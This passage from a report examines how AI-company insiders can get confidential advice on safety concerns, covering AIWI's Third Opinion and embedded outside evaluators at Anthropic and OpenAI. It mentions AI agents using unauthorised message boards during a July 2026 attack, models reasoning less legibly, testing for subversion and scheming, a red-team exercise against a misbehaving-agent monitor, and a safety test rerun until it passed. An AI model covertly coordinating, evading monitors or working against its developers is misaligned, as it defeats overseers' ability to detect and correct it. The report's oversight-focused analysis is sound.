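AIWI's website still offered Third Opinion in July 2026. AIWI does not appear to have published how many questions the service has received, how long the answers took or whether they helped. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, described the service at length in *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an August 2025 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, but gave no figures on its use.

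AIWI wants AI companies to publish how many internal reports they receive, and it could publish a yearly total for Third Opinion without exposing anybody. Without that total, nobody outside AIWI can tell how many people the service has helped, if any. A low total wouldn't prove that the service had failed. Koch estimates that only a few thousand people worldwide are in a position to notice the most serious problems, and that the number who ever need to raise one may be in the dozens.

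Many workers may not have heard of it. Koch said that over 90% of the insiders who answered AIWI's survey couldn't name a single whistleblower support organisation, and that about half had little confidence in their own ability to judge risks. He didn't say how many people answered.

The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, says he would have used such a service. In late 2022 he was an outside tester of GPT-4 before its release. OpenAI gave the testers a version that was supposed to refuse harmful requests, and he found its safeguards trivially easy to break. He asked whether the company had a safety standard to meet before launch, and nobody would tell him. He then described the situation to friends who worked on AI safety. They agreed that it sounded concerning, and one suggested going to the board. After he spoke to a board member, OpenAI dropped him from the programme, saying he had talked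 to people outside.

Labenz thinks a confidential service would have removed those grounds, although OpenAI might still have dropped him for going over his contacts' heads. This is his own account, and he has given AIWI money and volunteered for it. He also admits that when ChatGPT came out a few weeks later, he saw that OpenAI had better controls than it had shown him. His friends' advice was probably sound given the facts he had, but those facts made the company look worse than it was, and Third Opinion's experts would have had the same problem.

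### Turning the log into a question

The engineer might begin with the question she most wants answered: "Our new model failed a safety test nine times and passed on the tenth, and the report mentions only the last run. Is that deceptive?" An expert could give a useful answer, but by asking, the engineer would disclose nearly everything in the log. AIWI asks users to consider whether a well-informed colleague who read the question could work out who wrote it, and in this case anyone on her team could.

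She might then make her question too general and ask, "Is it acceptable to repeat a safety test?" This reveals nothing confidential, but an expert could only answer that it depends, which she already knew.

It would be better for the engineer to ask, "What are legitimate reasons for running a safety test again before a model's release? For each reason, what should the published report say about the earlier runs, and would any reason justify leaving them out?" She can ask this without saying that anybody has repeated a test. She is also asking the expert to separate the cases that she can't separate herself, such as a software crash, a repaired model and a team that simply kept trying.

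If this question reached her company the week before a launch, a colleague might still guess who had asked it. She could make that harder by asking in the same message about other reporting decisions, such as dropping test questions or changing the pass mark.

The best answer might come from outside AI. In a 1993 case against the drug maker Barr Laboratories, a US federal judge rejected the practice of retesting a failed batch until it passes. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance now allows a manufacturer to discard a failing result only if it can trace the failure to a laboratory error. The manufacturer should also set the maximum number of retests in advance, and consider the failing results along with the passing ones when deciding whether to release the batch.

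This wouldn't bind an AI company, but the engineer could apply it to the log in private. If the first nine runs had crashed, that would be like a laboratory error, and the team could reasonably discard them if it had a record of the crashes. If the team had repaired the model after each failure, the final version would be more like a new batch, which needs its own test. If nobody could explain the first nine runs, the team would have done roughly what the judge rejected. A quality specialist at a drug company could tell her all this without learning that she works in AI.

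### What she loses by leaving things out

In the earlier example, the engineer thinks there is a 20% chance that her concern is serious. The table shows how far an expert's answer would move that estimate, depending on how much the expert knows. The accuracy figures are invented.

| What the expert knows | Serious cases flagged | Harmless cases flagged | Chance it is serious if flagged | Chance it is serious if not flagged |
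|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole problem | 80% | 20% | 50% | 6% |
| Some of the important details | 70% | 30% | 37% | 10% |
| Very few details | 60% | 40% | 27% | 14% |

For the last row, take the same 500 workers as before. The expert flags 60 of the 100 serious concerns and 160 of the 400 harmless ones, so 60 of the 220 flagged concerns are serious, or 27%. Of the 280 that the expert doesn't flag, 40 are serious, or 14%. A warning therefore raises the engineer's estimate by only about seven points, and reassurance lowers it by about six. The expert's answer might still be worth having, because asking takes her little effort. If she had decided to see a lawyer once the chance that her concern was serious reached 25%, even this weak warning would be enough reason to go.

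She could try to make up for the missing details by asking more experts. If their mistakes were independent, and four experts who each knew very few details all flagged the concern, the chance would rise to about 56%, slightly higher than if one expert who knew everything had flagged it. But if the crucial fact is that the software crashed, and she withholds it from all four, they may all make the same mistake.

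Changing what she asks for probably helps more. The figures in the table are for an expert who gives a verdict on her case. If the expert instead gives her a rule with conditions, like the one for drug batches, she can supply the missing facts herself without telling anyone. The answer could then be almost as useful as one from an expert who had seen the log. This could still go wrong if the expert hadn't thought of a situation like hers, or if she applied the rule too kindly to her friends or too harshly to her manager.

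### Delays, courts and follow-up questions

AIWI warns that answers can take several weeks, though it says it can try to hurry. That is soon enough for a general question about how safety reports should work, but too late for one about a model that launches in a few days. The announcement's sample question is about which terms in an exit agreement would be unacceptable or illegal. This is a good threshold question because plenty of lawyers know what is normal. But some people leaving OpenAI in 2024 had only seven days to sign, so an answer after three weeks would have come too late.

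A court could also order AIWI to hand over conversations it hasn't yet deleted. AIWI acknowledges this and therefore tells users never to send anything confidential or personal. This is reasonable protection, because a court that obtained the engineer's improved question would learn only that somebody was curious about repeated tests. However, she would have to be just as careful in every later message. If an expert asks whether the model changed between runs, she should ask for an answer for each case, without saying which is true.

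AIWI doesn't guarantee anonymity, access to an expert, or correct advice from one. It also warns in its *Contact Hub*, a directory of support organisations, that its conversations with workers who want help choosing an organisation aren't privileged.

### Lawyers and support groups

The engineer could tell her own lawyer about the log itself, under the rules of privilege described earlier. But Koch says insiders often doubt that a lawyer would understand the technical problem, and AIWI acknowledges that most whistleblower support organisations have no AI specialists of their own. AIWI offers to put a worker's lawyer in touch with the experts it found for her question, where the law permits.

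AIWI also accepts questions from lawyers, so the engineer could describe the log to her lawyer, who could write and submit a safe question for her. This would take longer and might cost more, but a lawyer who knew both the facts and her contract would have checked the wording. It seems better if she suspects that the report broke the law or if she has already copied any files. If she only wants to know what is normal, she could reasonably start with Third Opinion.

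AIWI's directory also includes Psst, a nonprofit working in the US and the UK that offers privileged consultations with lawyers. People can leave information in its encrypted "safe", and Psst looks for others who have reported something similar. GIJN, a network for investigative journalists, says this matching addresses the fear of being the first to come forward. It cites Mark MacGann, a former Uber executive, who waited many months, hoping a worried colleague would go first.

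Matching could help when several teams have each seen part of a problem, as the whistleblowers at Boeing reportedly had, but it only works if other people use the safe. If five of the engineer's colleagues also knew about the ten runs, and each had a 10% chance of reporting them, the chance of a match would be 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 41%. She would learn from a match that someone else was worried, but both of them might have misread the same log.

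The Signals Network mostly helps people at a later stage. It offers legal representation, often free, as well as financial help, support in dealing with journalists, and safe housing, which the engineer doesn't yet need. AIWI says about a third of The Signals Network's roughly 40 cases in one year were in technology. The network's own *Whistleblowers & AI* puts technology and AI at 11% of its cases in 2025, when requests for help more than tripled. The two figures may cover different periods, but by either one, most of its cases come from other fields.

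Protect, a British charity, comes closer to what she needs. According to AIWI, its legal advisers handle about 3,000 cases a year and help people work out how to raise a concern safely. That caseload suggests many people will ask for advice if they know where to find it. But Protect's advisers specialise in British whistleblowing law and would still need someone else to explain the test.

### What happened in other professions

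Engineers have tried something like Third Opinion before. In 1996 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) opened a hotline that advised engineers on ethical problems at work. The institute's leaders suspended it the following year. Stephen Unger, an engineer who had campaigned for the hotline, criticized the suspension in *The Assault on IEEE Ethics Support* (1999). The leaders' worries included lawsuits, and the institute's bylaws later barred its ethics committee from advising individuals.

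The hotline was vulnerable because the people who ran it answered to an organisation that gained little from the advice and could lose a lot in a lawsuit. Third Opinion is better placed in one respect, because AIWI exists to help insiders. But AIWI is small, and is hosted by a German nonprofit, Whistleblower Netzwerk. In June 2026 its website listed ten people, at least three of them volunteers. One expensive lawsuit could do as much harm to Third Opinion as the fear of being sued did to the hotline.

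Aviation had more success. In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain near Washington, DC, after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had misunderstood a similar instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

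The Federal Aviation Administration set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. In 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System still operates, and NASA says it has received more than two million reports without ever exposing a reporter's identity.

NASA's aviation reporting system is confidential but not anonymous. As U4, an anti-corruption research centre, explains, the recipient of a confidential report knows who made it, while nobody knows who made an anonymous one. Because NASA's analysts have the reporter's name at first, they can ring a pilot to ask what happened. They then remove the identifying details, send the pilot proof of the report and add the edited report to a public database. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days,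 the FAA generally won't impose a penalty, provided the pilot meets a few other conditions. This protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

These arrangements probably explain why the system has lasted. NASA has no power to punish pilots, it can ask them for missing facts, and they have a selfish reason to report. Third Opinion has no power to punish the people who consult it either, but it can't protect them from their employer, and it must avoid the kind of facts that NASA's analysts ask for. It does, however, offer a second opinion on whether a worry is justified, which pilots who file reports don't get.

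AIWI currently deletes each conversation, so the next engineer who wonders about repeated tests has to start again. General answers to general questions contain no company secrets, so AIWI could follow the public database's example and publish them after a year, if the worker and the experts consented. This would slowly build up the precedents that AI workers lack. The delay would help protect the worker's identity, because an answer published a week after a controversial launch might reveal who had asked.

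Lawyers may offer the best precedent, because their duty of confidentiality is at least as strict as an AI worker's. The American Bar Association's model rules, which most US states have adopted in some form, let a lawyer reveal client information to get legal advice about whether her own conduct complies with the rules. This exception is easier to defend because the adviser is usually a lawyer too, with a similar duty of confidentiality. The rules also let a lawyer discuss a case as a hypothetical if the listener is unlikely to identify the client or the situation.

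The second rule is close to what Third Opinion asks of its users. But a lawyer accused of saying too much can rely on the text of her profession's rules, while the engineer can only hope that her company would interpret her contract the same way. A company could remove that doubt by adding a similar sentence to its confidentiality agreement, without revealing any of its secrets.

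## Outside evaluators working inside the companies

The engineer might be able to describe the log itself to an embedded evaluator, because her company has already cleared him to see some of its secrets. If he has also worked at rival companies, he may know whether their teams rerun failed tests, although his duties to those companies might limit what he can tell her.

Whether a worker can usefully consult an outside evaluator inside her company depends on terms she had no part in negotiating. She needs to know whether she may talk to the evaluator, what she may discuss, whether her company will find out, and what the evaluator can publish afterwards. OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to very different terms with evaluators.

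### Six days at OpenAI

Three outsiders, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, investigated the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face while working in OpenAI's offices. They were supposed to have two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

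OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents did, including the models' raw reasoning, and arranged conversations with staff. But the agreement covered only how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). The investigators couldn't assess whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the break-in went or whether the company had investigated it properly. Nearly all their data came from 7 to 13 July, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May.

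They also couldn't run the model behind most of the attack. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't use it either, according to the report as quoted in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*. They had so little time that they relied on AI agents to read most of the transcripts. Greenblatt wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

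The two OpenAI employees who had warned executives about weak monitoring could have found three well-qualified outsiders in their own building, but the agreement did not authorize those outsiders to assess OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI arranged the staff conversations, so it presumably knew who took part. It later dismissed Tomek Korbak, its technical contact for the investigation. Whatever the reason for the dismissal, it is unlikely to have encouraged others to volunteer.

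OpenAI could also redact the report. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reprints the opening, in which the investigators wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. One commenter on LessWrong still refused to call the work independent, because METR's access to future incidents depends on OpenAI's goodwill. That worry is fair for any evaluator who hopes to be invited back, but there is little sign that the investigators held back. They took no payment, described their limits openly and published findings that were unflattering to OpenAI.

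Two outsiders, one from METR and one from Redwood, eventually tested OpenAI's system for detecting misbehaving agents. They attacked it in a three-week exercise and found a number of new weaknesses. METR published the results on 22 October. A worker with doubts about this monitoring would have found these visitors much more useful than the ones in August, but she would have needed to know what each group had come to study.

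### METR at Anthropic

METR had worked with Anthropic before. When it reviewed the company's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it received internal documents and written answers, and interviewed key employees. The evaluator chooses whom to question in such interviews, so an engineer with a concern may never get to raise it if nobody thinks to interview them.

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced a much broader arrangement, under which six METR employees received company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risk, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. An ordinary employee can presumably start a conversation with them herself.

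A researcher can't tell METR everything. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story, lists customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as off limits. The exception for architecture protects valuable secrets, but some concerns are about architecture. A researcher who worried that a new design let a model reason without writing down its steps, as some OpenAI staff did that summer, could perhaps tell METR that the reasoning had become harder to read, but she couldn't explain the design that caused the change.

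Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. These terms seem to have required some negotiation. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published, and a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open.

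The agreement with METR is in the highest of three tiers. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest, where evaluators do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Permission to confide in METR may not extend to SecureBio, so an employee needs to know which evaluator she is talking to.

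Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison holds for access, but bank examiners are government officials, and US federal law forbids insured banks from firing an employee for telling an examiner about a possible violation of law. No equivalent law protects an employee who talks to METR. Anthropic also chose METR, whereas banks have less freedom to choose their regulators.

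### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's agreements of 16 November cover four organisations, and each has a specific job.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive the people who control them, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine four claims about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to work secretly against its developers. For example, they will test whether training rewarded such attempts and whether OpenAI could detect a model's reasoning about them.

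Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models, will help monitor and debug training. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience for Goodfire's work, so an employee should probably treat Goodfire's staff more like contractors than independent listeners. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion but was turned down, which at least suggests that Goodfire values its independence.

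Apollo has described its terms in the most detail. It can speak only to employees whom OpenAI has approved, though it can suggest names. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a repost of an NPR story. A worker OpenAI hasn't approved therefore can't consult Apollo in confidence.

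Under Apollo's publication rules, quoted by Thezvi, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it supports Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding looks bad. Apollo can't publish anything based on what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it (an "attestation" in the agreement) or Apollo establishes it from other evidence. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

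Apollo should check what employees say before publishing it as fact. An engineer who has seen only the log might say that her team hid nine failures when the software had really crashed nine times. But if Apollo asked OpenAI to confirm a claim, OpenAI would learn that somebody had talked. In the earlier example, only 12 people in the tent around a new model understood safety testing. If OpenAI had approved three of them to speak to Apollo, and Apollo asked it to confirm that the team ran a test ten times, OpenAI would suspect one of those three.

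OpenAI also has reason to be careful about outsiders who learn its secrets. In August METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but METR is a more attractive target now that it works inside two of the leading companies. This risk is a good reason to limit which files evaluators take away, but a weaker reason to tell the company each time an unlisted employee wants to ask them something.

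The table compares Anthropic's terms for METR with OpenAI's terms for Apollo.

| Question | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Which employees can talk to the evaluators? | Employees generally | Those OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest others |
| What can they discuss? | What they would tell a colleague in alignment risk, except customer data, privileged information and model architecture | Matters relevant to four agreed claims about subversion |
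| Does the company learn of the conversation? | Infobae and CNA mention no rule either way | Yes, if the employee isn't on the approved list |
| What can the evaluators see? | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see | Selected models, data and records, but not Slack |
| What can they publish? | Their findings, subject to narrow redactions that they can criticise | Two reports, with redactions and limits on what employees tell them |

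### Altman's September pledge

On 12 September, Sam Altman promised to match Anthropic's plan for embedded evaluators with employee-like access. Critics say OpenAI's November agreements fall well short. Thezvi points out that they cover short pilots without access to Slack, and that none of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. According to Head Topics, Korbak called the pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

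Mikita Balesni, another of the three dismissed safety researchers, wrote that in his last week at OpenAI he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate at all after Altman's promise, and says nobody had a good answer. Balesni and Korbak have a dispute with OpenAI, and the parent company of Mother Jones, which also criticised the agreements, is suing OpenAI. But anyone can compare the published terms with Altman's promise, and having to get approval to speak to each colleague is not ordinary employee access.

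Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She thinks these conversations matter because employees can tell evaluators what the evaluators have missed. Access to Slack could also help evaluators find what they have missed. If the engineer's colleagues had discussed the reruns there, an evaluator with access might have found the discussion without anyone having to report it.

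OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen the relationships and share what it learns. It also said assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list. There appears to be no binding standard, but OpenAI had several examples to draw on. AVERI, an institute founded by OpenAI's former policy research leader Miles Brundage, published a framework with four levels of assurance for AI audits, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). In October METR proposed that companies allow private staff interviews and publish assessments promptly. Anthropic had made its agreement with METR a month earlier.

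A short pilot is still a reasonable start, especially for a company that has just had a serious leak. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo called the arrangement an ambitious first step towards broader rights. But Apollo also holds that a truly independent assessment needs employee-level access, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*. The pledge would look more credible if OpenAI set a date for that access. The most definite extension so far is a second assessment by Transluce, planned for early 2027, which would last about eight weeks and cover more models.

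### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

None of the other three companies appears to have announced an embedded evaluator whom its staff can approach. Google and Meta did take part, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in a pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. They gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* also lists Meta's Muse Spark among the models tested for deception and sabotage. Both companies will therefore let outsiders examine their models, but workers can't confide in evaluators who have access only to the models.

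Google DeepMind has tried a form of outside testing that might have prevented the engineer's problem. MINT Research reports that three DeepMind staff described an arrangement in which Google can't see the evaluator's test prompts. A team that can't see the prompts can't easily train a model to pass the test, and an evaluator who also runs the test knows how many attempts it took.

xAI did not take part in METR's pilot, although METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists it among the companies that have provided access to models. Google, Meta and xAI all signed the White House accord in September, which calls for independent evaluations. The accord is voluntary, so it doesn't guarantee an engineer at any of them an evaluator she could talk to.

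### Could the engineer ask in confidence?

At Anthropic, the engineer could probably tell METR about the log. Neither the number of runs nor the wording of the safety report is in a forbidden category, and METR's job includes assessing the company's practices. She could give the evaluators the whole problem, so their answer would be much more useful than one from an expert who knew very few details. They might also look up the error messages and tell her that the software had crashed.

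If 60 employees with such questions each wanted two hours of help, six evaluators could handle them by spending 20 hours each. But neither Anthropic nor METR appears to have published how many employees have come forward.

She should be less sure that the conversation would stay private. METR's team works on Anthropic's laptops in Anthropic's offices, and a company can usually inspect messages on its own equipment. Before she mentions the log, she should ask the evaluators whether they would tell Anthropic who had raised it, and what they would do if the company asked. A conversation in a meeting room would leave less of a record than a message, although her colleagues might see her go in.

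At OpenAI, her chances depend on which test her team repeated. If it was an alignment evaluation, Transluce would be the best one to tell, since its job there is to judge the quality of those evaluations. However, it can speak only to researchers OpenAI has approved, and it can't publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally. If the test measured whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, it would fall outside the main task of all four organisations.

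If she was on an approved list and the test was in scope, she could have a useful conversation, though OpenAI would know she was one of the few people who could have had it. If she wasn't on the list, she could still ask the evaluators a threshold question about reruns, but Apollo might have to tell OpenAI about that too, because it could count as a substantive conversation. Third Opinion would give her more privacy, but its answers would be slower and less specific.

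### Would she be safe if the evaluator agreed?

METR's team might look at the log and tell the engineer that her team should have reported all ten runs. Because Anthropic encourages staff to share such information, the company would find it hard to argue that she had breached her confidentiality agreement. This encouragement is clearer permission than Korbak appears to have had at OpenAI.

METR could publish the finding without naming her. Its broad access would also help hide her, since the evaluators could have found the log themselves. If OpenAI had given an evaluator only a small set of files that didn't include the log, the company could infer that an employee had told him about it. Wide access to documents can therefore protect workers even if they never speak to the evaluator.

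But METR can't protect her from her manager, and California's AI law doesn't cover reports to outside evaluators. She would have a stronger claim if the company punished her for taking METR's opinion to someone the law does cover, such as the state Attorney General. METR's agreement would help show that she had reasonable cause for her suspicion.

This leaves her exposed between the conversation and the report. Anthropic could reduce that risk by promising in writing not to punish anyone for an honest question to METR, even if the concern is mistaken. OpenAI could make the same promise and let its assessors tell it what subjects unlisted employees had raised without identifying those employees.
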